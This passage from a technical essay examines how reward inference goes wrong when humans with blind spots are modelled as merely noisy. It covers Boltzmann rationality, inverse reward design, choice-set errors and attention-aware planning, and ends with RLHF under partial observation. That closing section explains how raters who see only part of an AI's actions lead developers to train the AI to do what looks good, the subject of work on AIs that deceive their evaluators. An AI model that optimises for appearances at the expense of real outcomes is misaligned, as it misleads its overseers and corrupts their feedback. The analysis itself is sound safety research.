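Suppose instead that the analyst already knows Ben's weights, perhaps from an interview, and uses his choices only to estimate β. Ben takes the better route 88% of the time in case 1 and 12% of the time in case 2. If the record contains equal numbers of each case, he takes the better route half the time overall, and the best-fitting β is 0. His choices then appear random, even though he follows his own assessment quite closely, and the AI has no reason to learn from his other choices, including his dependable ones about speed.

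The estimate of β also depends on the mix of cases in the record. If three quarters of them are case 1, Ben is right 69% of the time and the estimated β is 0.8. An analyst who measured β in one warehouse and used it in another would be mistaking an effect of the first warehouse's mix of routes for a trait of Ben's.

In the bottom row, Ben notices the scratches half the time. In case 2 he takes A 12% of the time when he notices them and 88% when he doesn't, which averages to 50%. To the analyst he seems indifferent between saving a minute and sparing two crates, so the analyst values a crate at half a minute, which is half its true weight. Suppose the AI then considers a route that saves a minute and scratches 1.5 extra crates on average. It scores the route at 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and takes it, although Ben's true reward for the route is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. It makes the same mistake whenever a route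 that saves a minute scratches between one and two extra crates.

The weight comes out at exactly half only because of the numbers in case 2. If A had scratched four extra crates there, Ben would have taken it 44% of the time and the analyst would have valued a crate at 0.28 minutes. When Ben doesn't notice damage, its size doesn't affect his choice, so greater damage makes him look more tolerant of each scratch.

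### Why a good fit is no reassurance

In these two cases, a Ben who never sees damage makes the same choices as a Ben who sees it and doesn't care. The wrong model therefore predicts his choices perfectly, and the analyst can't detect the mistake from them. The mistake only matters later, when the AI can measure damage and acts on a weight of zero for it.

Steinhardt and Evans describe this problem for inverse reinforcement learning in an essay on misspecified models. If a person has less information than the analyst assumes, the analyst may conclude that they don't value an outcome when they only failed to reach it. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed appears to like walking. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. Even a model that allows for the person's uncertain beliefs has trouble with this case, because people forget some strings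 of characters but not others.

They also simulate a person with nine days to finish a tedious task, who cares about it but puts it off until the last day. Their analyst assumes the person is rational apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, the analyst is very confident that the person doesn't care about the task. When the person then finishes it, the analyst attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise, so the estimate of how much they care jumps back to roughly where it was before the first day. The person's delay comes from procrastination, not a missing variable, but the analyst reaches the same two false explanations as Ben's analyst, first the wrong weight and then a low β.

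A low β can still be a useful warning. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies people who act on something missing from the robot's model, which is the reverse of Ben's case. For example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep a coffee cup upright, but the robot only has a feature for the cup's distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot interprets every push as being about that distance, learns a spurious weight, and starts to move up and down.

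Their robot therefore estimates β separately for each push, by comparing the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the cup's distance from the table by the same amount. A person who wanted the cup nearer the table would push straight down. If the person pushes mostly sideways, most of the effort does nothing to bring the cup nearer the table, so β comes out low and the robot barely changes its reward. This keeps the robot from learning something false, though it also doesn't learn to keep the cup upright.

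This warning wouldn't have caught the mistake about Ben. β falls when the robot lacks a variable that the person uses, because no setting of the robot's weights explains the behaviour well. But if the person lacks a variable that the robot has, a weight of zero on that variable explains the behaviour very well, so β stays high. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a related limit, because a robot may explain a person's input fairly well with the wrong features and take the remaining mismatch for slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the robot's set of possible rewards grows richer, and the only solution they see is a lot more human input.

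### Lava that the designer overlooked

In inverse reward design the person makes fewer choices, but each affects the inferred reward more. In Lavaland the development map had no lava, so Alice's proxy reward could give no information about it. Suppose instead that a strip of lava crosses the direct route on that map. Crossing it reduces her true reward by either 0 or 10, and the robot's prior gives the two equal probability. Going round reduces her true reward by 1. Alice can write a proxy that ignores lava, so that the robot drives straight across, or one that penalises it, so that the robot goes round. Suppose β is 1 and she writes the proxy that ignores lava.

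If Alice noticed the lava, her choice of proxy is evidence about whether lava is harmful. If it is harmful, the proxy that ignores lava earns −10 and the other earns −1, so she would write the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁹), or about 0.012%. If it is harmless, they earn 0 and −1, and she would write the first 73% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing that she wrote the first lowers the chance that lava is harmful from 50% to about 0.02%.

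If she didn't notice the lava, she had no reason to prefer either proxy, so we can assume she was equally likely to pick either one. The robot then learns nothing about lava from her choice, and the chance that lava is harmful stays at 50%. If the robot thinks she was as likely to have noticed the lava as to have missed it, it must average the two cases. The probability that she would write the proxy she did is then 25% if lava is harmful and 62% if it is harmless, so the chance that lava is harmful is 25/(25 + 62), or about 29%.

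| What the robot assumes about Alice | Chance that lava is harmful | Average cost of crossing | Cost of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| She surely noticed the lava | 0.02% | 0.002 | 1 |
| She noticed it with probability 0.5 | 29% | 2.9 | 1 |
| She surely did not notice it | 50% | 5 | 1 |

The robot in the top row drives over the lava, which is the right choice under its assumptions. The other two go round it, even if they only maximise expected reward. A robot needs to put the chance of an oversight at only a little above 15% or so for the detour to have the higher expected reward.

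Risk-averse planning gives little protection in the top row because the robot has mistakenly become almost certain that lava is not harmful. The planner that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used looks for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior. If it drew 100 samples here, the chance that any of them made lava harmful would be under 2%.

The original method can handle a variable that was absent from development, but not one that was present and overlooked. Its likelihood fails when Alice doesn't notice part of the development environment, because she could then plausibly write a proxy that leads to terrible behaviour there. Mindermann and colleagues keep the same likelihood when their agent chooses questions for the designer.

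More proxies can make the error worse. Suppose Alice writes a proxy that ignores lava for each of two environments that contain it. A robot that treats her choices as independent and assumes she noticed the lava puts the chance of harm at about one in 35 million. If the robot instead starts out thinking it equally likely that she noticed the lava both times or that she overlooked it both times and picked a new proxy each time, it still puts the chance of harm at 24%. The second proxy is weak evidence because whatever hid the lava from her the first time probably hid it again.

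Alice would notice a robot melting in lava and revise the proxy, but harm is often less visible. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hadfield-Menell on AXRP, suggested a version in which the robot crosses the lava unharmed and burns the hands of whoever touches it afterwards. A designer watching the test would see the robot reach its target quickly.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a more realistic example, a simulated care robot trained to scratch a patient's itch using a reward that a language model wrote and revised. The robot scored at least 75% on the benchmark's own reward, yet at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The simulation included this force, but it is hard to see on video. Two raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks such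 as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks. These figures are rough because there were only two raters. A person who revised such a reward by watching videos could easily leave force out, and a robot that relied on the record of the test would infer that the person had considered force and found it unimportant.

### Can a lower β make the robot careful enough?

A robot that assumes Alice noticed everything could still become cautious about lava if it modeled her choices as noisy. In the example, noise alone raises the chance of harm to 29% only when β is about 0.14. At that β, Alice would write the proxy that ignores lava 22% of the time even if crossing it lowered the reward by 10.

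But β applies to the whole proxy. Suppose the robot also considers it equally likely that Alice prefers dirt to grass by one point or grass to dirt by one point, and her proxy favours dirt. With β = 1, she expresses such a preference correctly 73% of the time, so the robot becomes 73% sure that she prefers dirt. With β = 0.14, she expresses it correctly only 53.5% of the time, so the robot learns almost nothing. It would need about seven proxies that favour dirt to become as sure as it would from one proxy with β = 1.

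In becoming cautious about lava, the robot has lost its knowledge about grass, even though Alice looked at the grass and thought about it. No value of β avoids this, because the robot needs to doubt one part of her proxy and trust the rest.

### Which development environment?

Hadfield-Menell describes two readings of the development environment. The literal reading is the recorded test setting, and the mental reading is the setting the designer has in mind. Whether the robot treats the lava as present depends on which reading it uses. On AXRP, he compared the mental reading to following instructions well. An employee who doesn't know what circumstances the boss has in mind will misinterpret the request, so those circumstances are a large part of what the employee needs to work out.

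In Lavaland the two readings agree, because lava is missing from both the map and Alice's mind. They come apart when lava is on the map and she overlooks it. The literal reading gives the top row of the lava table, the mental reading gives the bottom row, and the middle row belongs to a robot that is unsure which of two pictures she had in mind. In symbols, with M now standing for the designer's picture, the robot uses

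P(v | w) = sum over M of P(M) × P(v | w, M)

Each term on the right is the original IRD likelihood, so the method can represent an overlooked variable without a new theory of choice, as long as the robot considers several development environments. The robot must then compute the normalising constant, which is computationally demanding, for every M it considers. Choosing P(M) is harder still, because a test log records what was on the map but not what Alice looked at.

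The distinction also affects advice that Hadfield-Menell gave in the same interview. He said that a designer who realises the development environment lacks something the robot will meet should add it. This works when the designer realises it and then attends to the result. If a colleague adds lava to the test map and Alice doesn't notice, the probability that lava is harmful falls from 50% to 0.02% for a robot that uses the literal reading, so the larger map makes the robot more dangerous. Large, automatically generated test suites carry this risk because they contain many details that no designer inspects.

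When the interview turned to how a designer might anticipate the robot's inferences, Filan suggested that the designer's problem might need a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the planner can't see the whole state of the world and acts on a belief about it. Hadfield-Menell replied cautiously that IRD is meant for situations in which people aren't thinking very much, and that going further would require a richer cognitive model of how people design rewards and get them wrong.

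The lava example indicates what a POMDP could add. Suppose Alice thinks there is one chance in seven of lava on the route, and knows that the robot will see it if it is there. The choice between the proxies then matters to her only if there is lava, so every difference between them shrinks to a seventh of its size. With β = 1, the chance that lava is harmful is 29%, the same as with the β of 0.14. But the discount now applies only to lava. Alice is certain that the map contains dirt and grass, so the robot stays 73% sure that she prefers dirt. If she never thought of lava, and so gives it no probability, the same calculation returns the prior of 50% that lava is harmful.

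A belief thus acts like a separate reliability for each thing the designer might have missed, which the single β couldn't provide. The robot still has to find out what she believed, and it can't do this from the proxy alone, because a designer who thinks lava is unlikely may well write the same proxy as one who thinks it is harmless.

### Options that never came to mind

The same mistake can also arise when the robot is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper choosing between two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, and the other is cheaper and contains more. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two packs infers that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

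The choice set is the set of options a person actually chooses from. For some kinds of feedback, including proxy rewards, a robot has to guess it. In IRD, the choice set is the collection of proxies in the normalising constant. If it never occurred to Alice that a reward could penalise lava, that proxy wasn't among her options. In the example, only one proxy was left, so her writing it gives the robot no information and the chance of harm stays at 50%.

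Ben's blindness led his analyst to infer a weight of zero, but a wrong choice set can reverse the sign of the inferred weight. In another of their examples, a person can demonstrate only two routes, both long and full of lava, and she picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly believes that she could have shown it several shorter routes with less lava. By her true reward, her route is the worst of those the robot considers, so the robot infers that she likes long routes and wants to touch lava.

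Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors about the choice set do no harm on average. The proof assumes that the person would give the same feedback whether she had her own options or the ones the robot imagines. It also assumes that errors in either direction are equally likely, so that harmful mismatches are offset by helpful ones. If lava is harmless, Alice meets the first condition, because a proxy that ignores lava is the best one she could write anyway. The robot overestimates how many options she considered, which makes it more confident of something true. If lava is harmful, the result doesn't apply, because the best proxy is one she never thought of.

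They suggest erring towards assuming a large choice set, which they argue should make the most damaging kind of mismatch less likely. They did not test this suggestion, and they say that the randomly drawn choice sets in most of their simulations aren't realistic. The suggestion is bad when Alice has overlooked a danger, because assuming that she considered more than she did is the error that sends the robot over the lava.

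### Taking slips and weak preferences for blindness

A robot that has learned to suspect blind spots can make the opposite error and mistake noise for one. Suppose Alice prefers dirt to grass and writes proxy rewards for three environments, each containing both. Two of the proxies favour dirt by a point, and the third favours grass by mistake. A robot that treats this as noise with β = 1 lets one proxy cancel another and ends up 73% sure that she prefers dirt. A robot that takes the inconsistency as a sign that she never considered grass discards all three proxies and stays at 50%.

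Weak preferences are even easier to mistake for a failure to see the damage. Ana, another warehouse manager, sees every scratch but minds each one only a tenth as much as Ben does. With β = 2, she takes route A in case 2 83% of the time, while Ben takes it 88% of the time when he can't see the damage. If an AI infers that Ana missed the scratches and applies Ben's weight to them, it will choose B for her, although A is better by 0.8 on her true reward.

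Economists have met this confusion in surveys where people choose between products or journeys described by a list of attributes, such as price and travel time. They call ignoring an attribute "attribute non-attendance". A common way to estimate it sorts people into two classes for each attribute, one with a weight of exactly zero and one with a weight estimated from the data. The analyst takes the share of people in the zero class as the share who ignored the attribute. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that this confuses people who ignore an attribute with people who give it a different weight. Ana would be put in the zero class, because her weight is much closer to zero than to Ben's.

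When Hess and colleagues also let tastes vary within the classes, their model fitted the choices significantly better. The implied rate of ignoring attributes fell substantially, in some cases to zero. They call for re-examining the many studies that had reported high rates. Their respondents were answering surveys, not writing rewards, but the lava example uses the same kind of two-way split, since it allows lava a penalty of only 0 or 10. If Alice noticed the lava and thought it deserved a penalty of half a point, less than that of the detour, a reward that ignored lava would have been the right one to write. A robot that considered only 0 and 10 would have to explain her proxy as indifference or oversight.

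Banerjee and colleagues' attention-aware inverse planning infers a person's attentional biases from their behaviour. Methods like this, which try to learn what people overlook, must also allow for weak or missing preferences. Otherwise they mistake not caring about something for not noticing it.

The robot also loses more from one mistake than from the other. If it wrongly assumes that Alice considered the lava, it loses 9 more by crossing than it would have lost by going round. If it wrongly assumes that she overlooked the lava, it makes a needless detour and loses 1. Wrongly suspecting an oversight is therefore the smaller error on a single occasion, but designers leave many things out of a reward on purpose. If fewer than one in ten of the omitted things is harmful, a robot that goes round them all will lose more in detours than it saves.

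## What have experiments found when people with systematic errors are modelled as noisy?

The worked examples used invented numbers and only one or two choices at a time. A longer and more varied record might give an analyst enough clues to avoid the mistake. Researchers have tested this mostly with simulated people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain why in *Human irrationality*. Researchers can't choose which bias a real person has, and they don't know the person's true reward, so they can't check whether the inferred reward is right. Only two of the five studies discussed here include real people (seven in one and ten in the other), and neither concerns attention. In all five, the robot learns from demonstrations or similar feedback, not from a written proxy reward, so the results bear on inverse reward design only by analogy. The studies are also not fully independent, because Anca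 Dragan, who co-wrote the original IRD paper, is a co-author of four of them.

### Recovering a driver's blind spots

Banerjee and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their simulated driver has a bias λ for each kind of object, positive if she tends to include it in her construal and negative if she tends to leave it out. Attention-aware inverse planning estimates these biases from her driving. The analyst can't see which construal the driver drew, so she adds up the possibilities:

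P(trip | λ) = sum over C of P(trip | C) × P(C | λ)

The first factor is the probability that someone planning on construal C would make this trip. The second is the probability that a driver with these biases would draw C. The analyst multiplies the result across all recorded trips and looks for the maximum-likelihood estimate, the biases that make the product largest.

Suppose including a patch of ice is worth 3 more to the driver than leaving it out, and she avoids the ice whenever she includes it and crosses it whenever she doesn't. Without a bias, she would include it 95% of the time. If she crosses the ice on 73% of recorded trips, she includes it only 27% of the time, which implies a bias of −4.

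In the recovery test, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers, each with her own biases for ice, traffic cones and parked cars, drawn at random between −50 and 50. Each driver made 125 trips, five on each of 25 small road layouts. The researchers estimated each driver's three biases together. The estimates for ice and cones were accurate over a wide range of values, but those for parked cars were often poor.

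The difference arises because hitting a cone loses 10 points, while hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. If including a parked car is worth 150 more than leaving it out, a driver with a bias of −50 still favours including it by 100, and a driver with a bias of +50 favours it by 200. Both include it practically every time and drive the same way, so the analyst can't tell from their trips which bias each has. This doesn't matter if the analyst only wants to predict driving on these roads, but it could matter elsewhere. Where overlooking a parked car loses only 20 points, the driver with a bias of −50 would overlook it and the other would not, and the analyst would have no warning of this.

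### Can a false preference imitate a blind spot?

Banerjee and colleagues tested how well an ordinary reward, without construals, could explain the same driving. They recorded 100 trips by a driver with a bias of −10 for ice, +10 for cones and 0 for parked cars, then fitted an IRL model to them. They gave the model the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. The fit could adjust β, an extra reward for driving over ice between cones, a rate of completely random actions, and the discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

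The fitted model still drove differently from the original driver. Its trips were noisier, and some never reached the goal. The original driver crossed the two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted model crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the recorded trips. They tried three versions of IRL with progressively more adjustable parameters, and even the most flexible one fitted the trips poorly compared with the attention-aware model.

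A likely reason is that IRL assumes the driver knows how ice affects the car. An extra reward can explain why she risks a skid, but not why she plans the rest of the route as if the road were dry. Indifference to damage explained Ben's choices perfectly because scratches only changed the score of a route. Ice also changes where the car goes, so a driver who overlooks it leaves more evidence in her behaviour. An analyst who checks how well her model fits might notice this kind of error.

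The comparison uses a single road layout, which Banerjee and colleagues chose to show that IRL can fail, so it doesn't show how often IRL would fail. The attention-aware model also had an advantage because it had generated the trips. Because the true reward was known apart from the invented bonus for ice, the experiment mainly tested whether IRL could reproduce the behaviour, and didn't test how much reward a robot would lose by acting on a wrongly inferred reward.

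### Recorded traffic, simulated drivers

Real roads contain too many objects for the analyst to solve a new planning problem for every construal, so Banerjee and colleagues hid vehicles from one driving policy already trained in a simulator. In one motorway scene, the policy went round a car ahead when every vehicle was visible. It drove in much the same way when only that car was visible. When only an irrelevant car behind was visible, it drove straight towards its goal and crashed.

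They selected ten scenes of close interaction, such as merging and giving way, from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a set of traffic recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo. On each trip, the simulated driver attended to only one other vehicle. Her three biases determined whether she favoured vehicles based on their position relative to her direction of travel, their own heading, and whether they were getting closer to her. With 80 nine-second trips for each of 215 simulated drivers, the researchers recovered all three biases reliably. When they varied the amount of data from 1.5 to 75 minutes of driving, the estimation errors levelled off at about 12 minutes.

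The surrounding traffic followed the paths of real vehicles, but the drivers whose biases the researchers estimated were all simulated, because the dataset records where vehicles went and not what their drivers did with the controls. Twelve minutes is therefore how much data the method needs when its model of the driver is exactly right. Real drivers also have other biases, and they can notice a hazard halfway through a trip, whereas the simulated drivers keep the same construal until the end. The researchers also had to list the possible biases in advance.

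The most serious limitation for inverse reward design (IRD) is that the analyst already knows the reward. In IRD the reward is unknown, so a driver who crosses ice may have overlooked the ice or may not mind skidding. Banerjee and colleagues leave estimating rewards and attention jointly to future work.

### When inference is worse than no inference

Chan and colleagues studied a wider range of errors, producing each bias by changing one part of the Bellman update. This standard planning calculation values a situation by taking the best available action and adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the situations it may lead to. An optimistic planner, for example, inflates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic one looks only a few steps ahead. Someone with an illusion of control treats random events as more predictable than they are. Others feel losses more strongly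 than gains, or care mainly about the best moment of an experience.

Their main test used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person with one of the biases acted for up to 30 steps, and the robot calculated the exact probability of each reward function. The researchers compared a robot that knew the person's bias with one that assumed Boltzmann noise (β = 10).

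Each robot's score is its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes score especially badly. With two equally likely rewards, a robot that learns nothing scores 0.69, while one that becomes 99% sure of the wrong reward scores 4.6.

By this measure, treating a biased person as noisy could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior. Choosing the wrong model also mattered much more than which bias the person had. The same pattern appeared in a simulated driving task. In a small grid example, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. The Boltzmann robot assumes that she weighed both, and infers that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one. This resembles an error of partial observability,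 although her attention is not the cause.

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better in many cases than one that assumed noise. Even confusing two kinds of myopia, steeply discounting the future and planning only a few steps ahead, was better than assuming noise. If this holds for attention, which they did not test, a robot that knows people overlook things might gain something even from a rough guess about how often they do.

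They also found that a biased person can reveal more about her reward than a rational one, if the robot has the right model of her. In the driving task, the robot had to tell apart four possible weights on keeping to a target speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever weight she had, so her driving revealed almost nothing, and the robot gave the true weight a probability of about 25%, as it had before watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead also merged at low weights, but at high ones she left the road to overtake. After watching her, the robot gave the true weight about 50%. (These percentages are averages calculated from the log losses.)

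Ordinary noise can help in the same way. If one option is worth 0, a perfectly rational person always takes the other, whether it is worth 1 or 2. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 takes the better option 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and 88% when it is worth 2, so a robot that knows β can infer from the frequency of her mistakes how strong her preference is. When the robot mistakes a person's bias for noise, it infers the strength of her preference from choices that the bias caused.

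### When the robot is wrong about the options

Freedman and colleagues isolated another error by simulating people who always demonstrate the best route among those they consider. The robot interprets each demonstration with the Boltzmann model, and its only mistake is about which routes the person considered.

The experiments used four 20-by-20 grids with lava of varying intensity and a goal in one corner. The robot was given the goal's value, 2 points, and had to infer the weights on lava and on each time step. For each kind of mismatch, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets on each grid, making 24 cases, and compared the robot with one given the person's real choice set. They measured how spread out each robot's probabilities were and how much true reward it earned. The table shows the typical effect on confidence.

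| Options the robot assumes she considered | Did she consider the best option? | Effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of those she did | Yes | Too high |
| All of those she did, and others | Yes | Too low |
| Some of those she did, and others | Yes | Too high |
| All of those she did, and others | No | Too low |
| Some of those she did, and others | No | No clear direction |

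An inattentive person belongs in one of the two rows where the robot assumes the person considered more options than they did. In these simulations, the extra options made the robot less confident. The opposite happened in the lava example because Alice had only one proxy to choose from, so any option the robot added could only make it more confident. The direction of the effect therefore depends on which other options the person considered.

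The loss in reward was usually small, with a median of zero in every row, because the robot's beliefs often changed without changing its best route. When the person had considered the best option, assuming too few options and assuming too many had exactly opposite effects, consistent with the proof about harmless mismatches. This does not show that a robot can safely make a routine assumption that people notice everything.

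Some losses were far larger than the averages, and most of these were in the bottom row. Losses there could be ten times the largest loss in either of the rows that differed from it in only one respect. The worst cases are like the earlier example in which the robot concludes that a person wants to touch lava.

Freedman and colleagues also built one case around a mistake that people might make. On a fifth grid, the simulated person takes the word "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, so she never considers a route that avoids the lava but ends elsewhere, and she demonstrates a long route through lava. The robot assumes that she considered and rejected the safer route, and it earns 0.666 points less than a robot with the right choice set. It is also less confident than it should be, but this doesn't protect it because it maximises expected reward, like the robot that drove over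 unfamiliar lava in the earlier example.

### What fitting β can repair

These failures don't rule out the noisy model for everyone with a systematic error, because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which makes the robot rely a good deal on the person's choices. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) test what happens if the robot estimates β instead. They give the person a known reward, ask her to act on it, and find the β that best explains her actions. The robot then uses this β to infer an unknown reward from her later behaviour.

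Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, with a reward for each of the four colours. They fitted β to five responses that the simulated person gave on each of four known rewards. A robot using this β was then compared with one using a default of 1 and one that knew the person's exact bias. They measured regret on a scale from 0, where the robot earns as much as it could if it knew the true reward, to 1, where it does no better than acting at random.

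Fitting β reduced regret when the person was myopic or cared mainly about the most intense moments. When she had both biases, regret was 0.37 for the default robot, 0.11 for the robot with the fitted β, and 0.05 for the robot with the right model. The standard errors of the last two figures, 0.08 and 0.10, are too large to tell them apart. In many of the settings with a single bias, however, the gap between these two robots was large.

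Most of the benefit seems to come from not overestimating how reliably the person chooses well. If she makes a choice that is 3 points worse than the best one, the probability of that choice under her true reward is at most 5% when β = 1 and at most 0.012% when β = 3. A robot that assumes β = 3 will therefore favour some other reward that makes the choice sensible. Consistent with this, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results for a myopic person closer to those with a fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse.

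This largely reconciles the two studies. At β = 0 the robot ignores the behaviour and keeps its prior, so some low value of β will always stop inference from doing worse than the prior. Chan and colleagues showed how badly inference can go when β is too high for a biased person, and Ghosal and colleagues showed that a calibrated β avoids much of this harm. Their β values are not directly comparable, since β depends on the scale of the rewards. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing too low when the right value is unknown, which suits a person whose errors are spread over everything she does, but not a designer like Alice with a single blind spot.

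Fitting β did not help the robot infer the reward when the person was optimistic. Of the three biases, though, optimism is the closest to partial observability, because an optimistic person plans with the wrong probabilities. To find out why fitting β failed, Ghosal and colleagues compared her behaviour with what a Boltzmann person would do under each of the other possible rewards. When she was very optimistic or very pessimistic, all the rewards explained her behaviour about equally badly, so the robot could not pick out the true one. At one extreme of myopia, all the rewards explained her behaviour about equally well, and fitting β failed there too. The quality of the fit therefore did not indicate whether the robot had found the right reward.

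The attention experiment had a similar result. Banerjee and colleagues also fitted β, along with much else, and still could not reproduce the behaviour of a driver who overlooked ice. Both results come from simulations, but they suggest that a fitted β helps least when the person is mistaken about her situation.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven real people, aged 21 to 58. Each participant saw a reward for every colour and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. For the demonstrations, they steered a dot with the arrow keys while the game ran at six steps a second, and the dot kept sliding if they pressed nothing. For the comparisons, they chose between two routes with no time limit. The researchers estimated β from four of the reward functions and tested the estimate on the fifth.

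The fitted β gave significantly better results than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), but not for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), because a robot with a fitted β can request comparisons from someone who demonstrates badly. The errors came from real people, but the researchers had deliberately made the controls difficult, and the tile colours and their rewards were on the screen throughout. The study therefore shows that β can account for clumsiness under time pressure, but not how well it would model a person who had overlooked one of the colours.

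### When small errors in the human model stay small

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the model gets worse. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this. They measure the model's error by the relative entropy between the person's real choice probabilities and those in the robot's model, then examine how far the inferred reward can be from the true one.

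Hong and colleagues show that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her reward favours numbers near 0 or near 1, depending on an unknown weight. The robot sees her pick exactly 1 and concludes that she likes high numbers. In fact she likes low ones, but is also drawn to a tiny range around 1. Because that range is so narrow, the robot's model of her is almost perfect on average, yet it infers the opposite of her real preference. Hong and colleagues point out that this happens only because her quirk affects the exact choice the robot observed, which they consider unlikely in practice.

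The encouraging result rules out such cases by assumption. If the probabilities of a person's choices change smoothly enough with her reward, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average relative entropy

where c measures how sharply her choices distinguish one reward from another. Under this condition, halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. Roughly, the condition says that once an action has become less attractive as a weight increases, it can't become more attractive again as the weight increases further. The researchers give a simple navigation problem that breaks it, where going up is best when the weight is low or high but not when it is in between.

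They then used simulations to test how the error in the reward varied with the error in the model of the person. On three grids, the person either underestimated the chance of slipping off course or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the person either misjudged the power of the engines or was still learning to play. In every case, when the error in the model was small, so was the error in the reward. The formula is less reassuring than these results. For someone with false beliefs about how the world works, its limit on the model error contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. On these grids γ was 0.98, which makes the factor 2,500 and the guarantee very loose.

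In the test with real people, ten demonstrators played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. People tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. To infer where the pad was, the robot used a series of models of the player, starting with a near-perfect one and mixing in more and more of the human policy. As the share of the human policy grew, the robot's estimate improved steadily, with no sign that a small remaining error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

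This is the best evidence with real people that better models of human error lead to better inferred rewards, and the error was systematic. However, the unknown reward was a single number, and every player was trying to reach the pad, so the pad's position affected everything they did. The method also needed a model of their play to mix in, which the researchers got from demonstrations of a task whose true reward they already knew.

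The encouraging result doesn't always cover blind spots. Suppose that only 1% of Ben's recorded choices involve scratched crates. With β = 2, he takes the faster route in 88% of those cases because he never sees the damage, while the analyst's model, which has the right weights, predicts 12%. Averaged over all his choices, the relative entropy is only 0.015, about as much as mistaking a fair coin for one that lands heads 59% of the time. But if the record is long enough, an analyst who keeps β at 2 and fits the weights will still conclude that damage doesn't matter to Ben at all.

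This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a person's choices to respond to every weight in her reward. Ben's choices would be the same however much he minded damage. Hong and colleagues also assume that a robot with the right model of the person could identify the true reward, and here it couldn't. Similarly, if a designer overlooks lava, a robot could predict nearly everything she writes and still be completely wrong about lava.

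## What happens when the people who rate an AI see only part of what it did?

A designer usually writes only a few proxy rewards, but a company training a language model can collect thousands of human ratings. With that many ratings, careless mistakes largely cancel out, but a mistake remains if most raters make it because they couldn't see the same part of what the AI did.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to people's choices between pairs of outputs, and then train the AI to produce outputs that score highly on it. The standard fit uses the Boltzmann rule for two options. If s and s′ are two trajectories, and the return G is the total reward along a trajectory, then

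P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β × [G(s) − G(s′)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The rule allows for noise through β, but it has no term for anything the rater could not see.

If the rule holds, noise only increases the number of comparisons developers need. When a rater with β = 1 prefers one output 88% of the time, its return must be 2 higher than the other's. A rater with β = 0.1 would prefer it only 55% of the time, so developers would need many more comparisons to find the same difference. With enough comparisons, the fit recovers the return of every trajectory up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) start from this result in *When Your AIs Deceive You* and examine what happens to it when the rater sees only part of what the AI did.

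### Rating what seems to have happened

In their model, the rater receives an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s | o) about which trajectory produced it. She then compares expected returns under that belief:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β × [G_B(o) − G_B(o′)])

G_B(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

A rater who sees only part of what the AI did is as reliable as the rater in the standard model, but she is rating what she thinks happened. Users of ChatGPT, for example, often rate its answers without seeing the web pages it read.

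If developers apply the standard fit to her choices, they recover G_B, which measures how good a trajectory looks, and mistake it for G. They then train the AI to do whatever looks best. Lang and colleagues prove this for unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the rater. The developers recover the same wrong return function whatever the value of β, but they need fewer comparisons from a careful rater (β = 5) than from a careless one (β = 0.5).

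The rater makes mistakes partly because she doesn't know how the AI tends to behave. If she knew its exact policy and reasoned perfectly, she could calculate the policy's expected return, and her ratings would be right on average even if she saw nothing the AI did. In practice she has to guess the policy, which changes during training.

### A hidden error message

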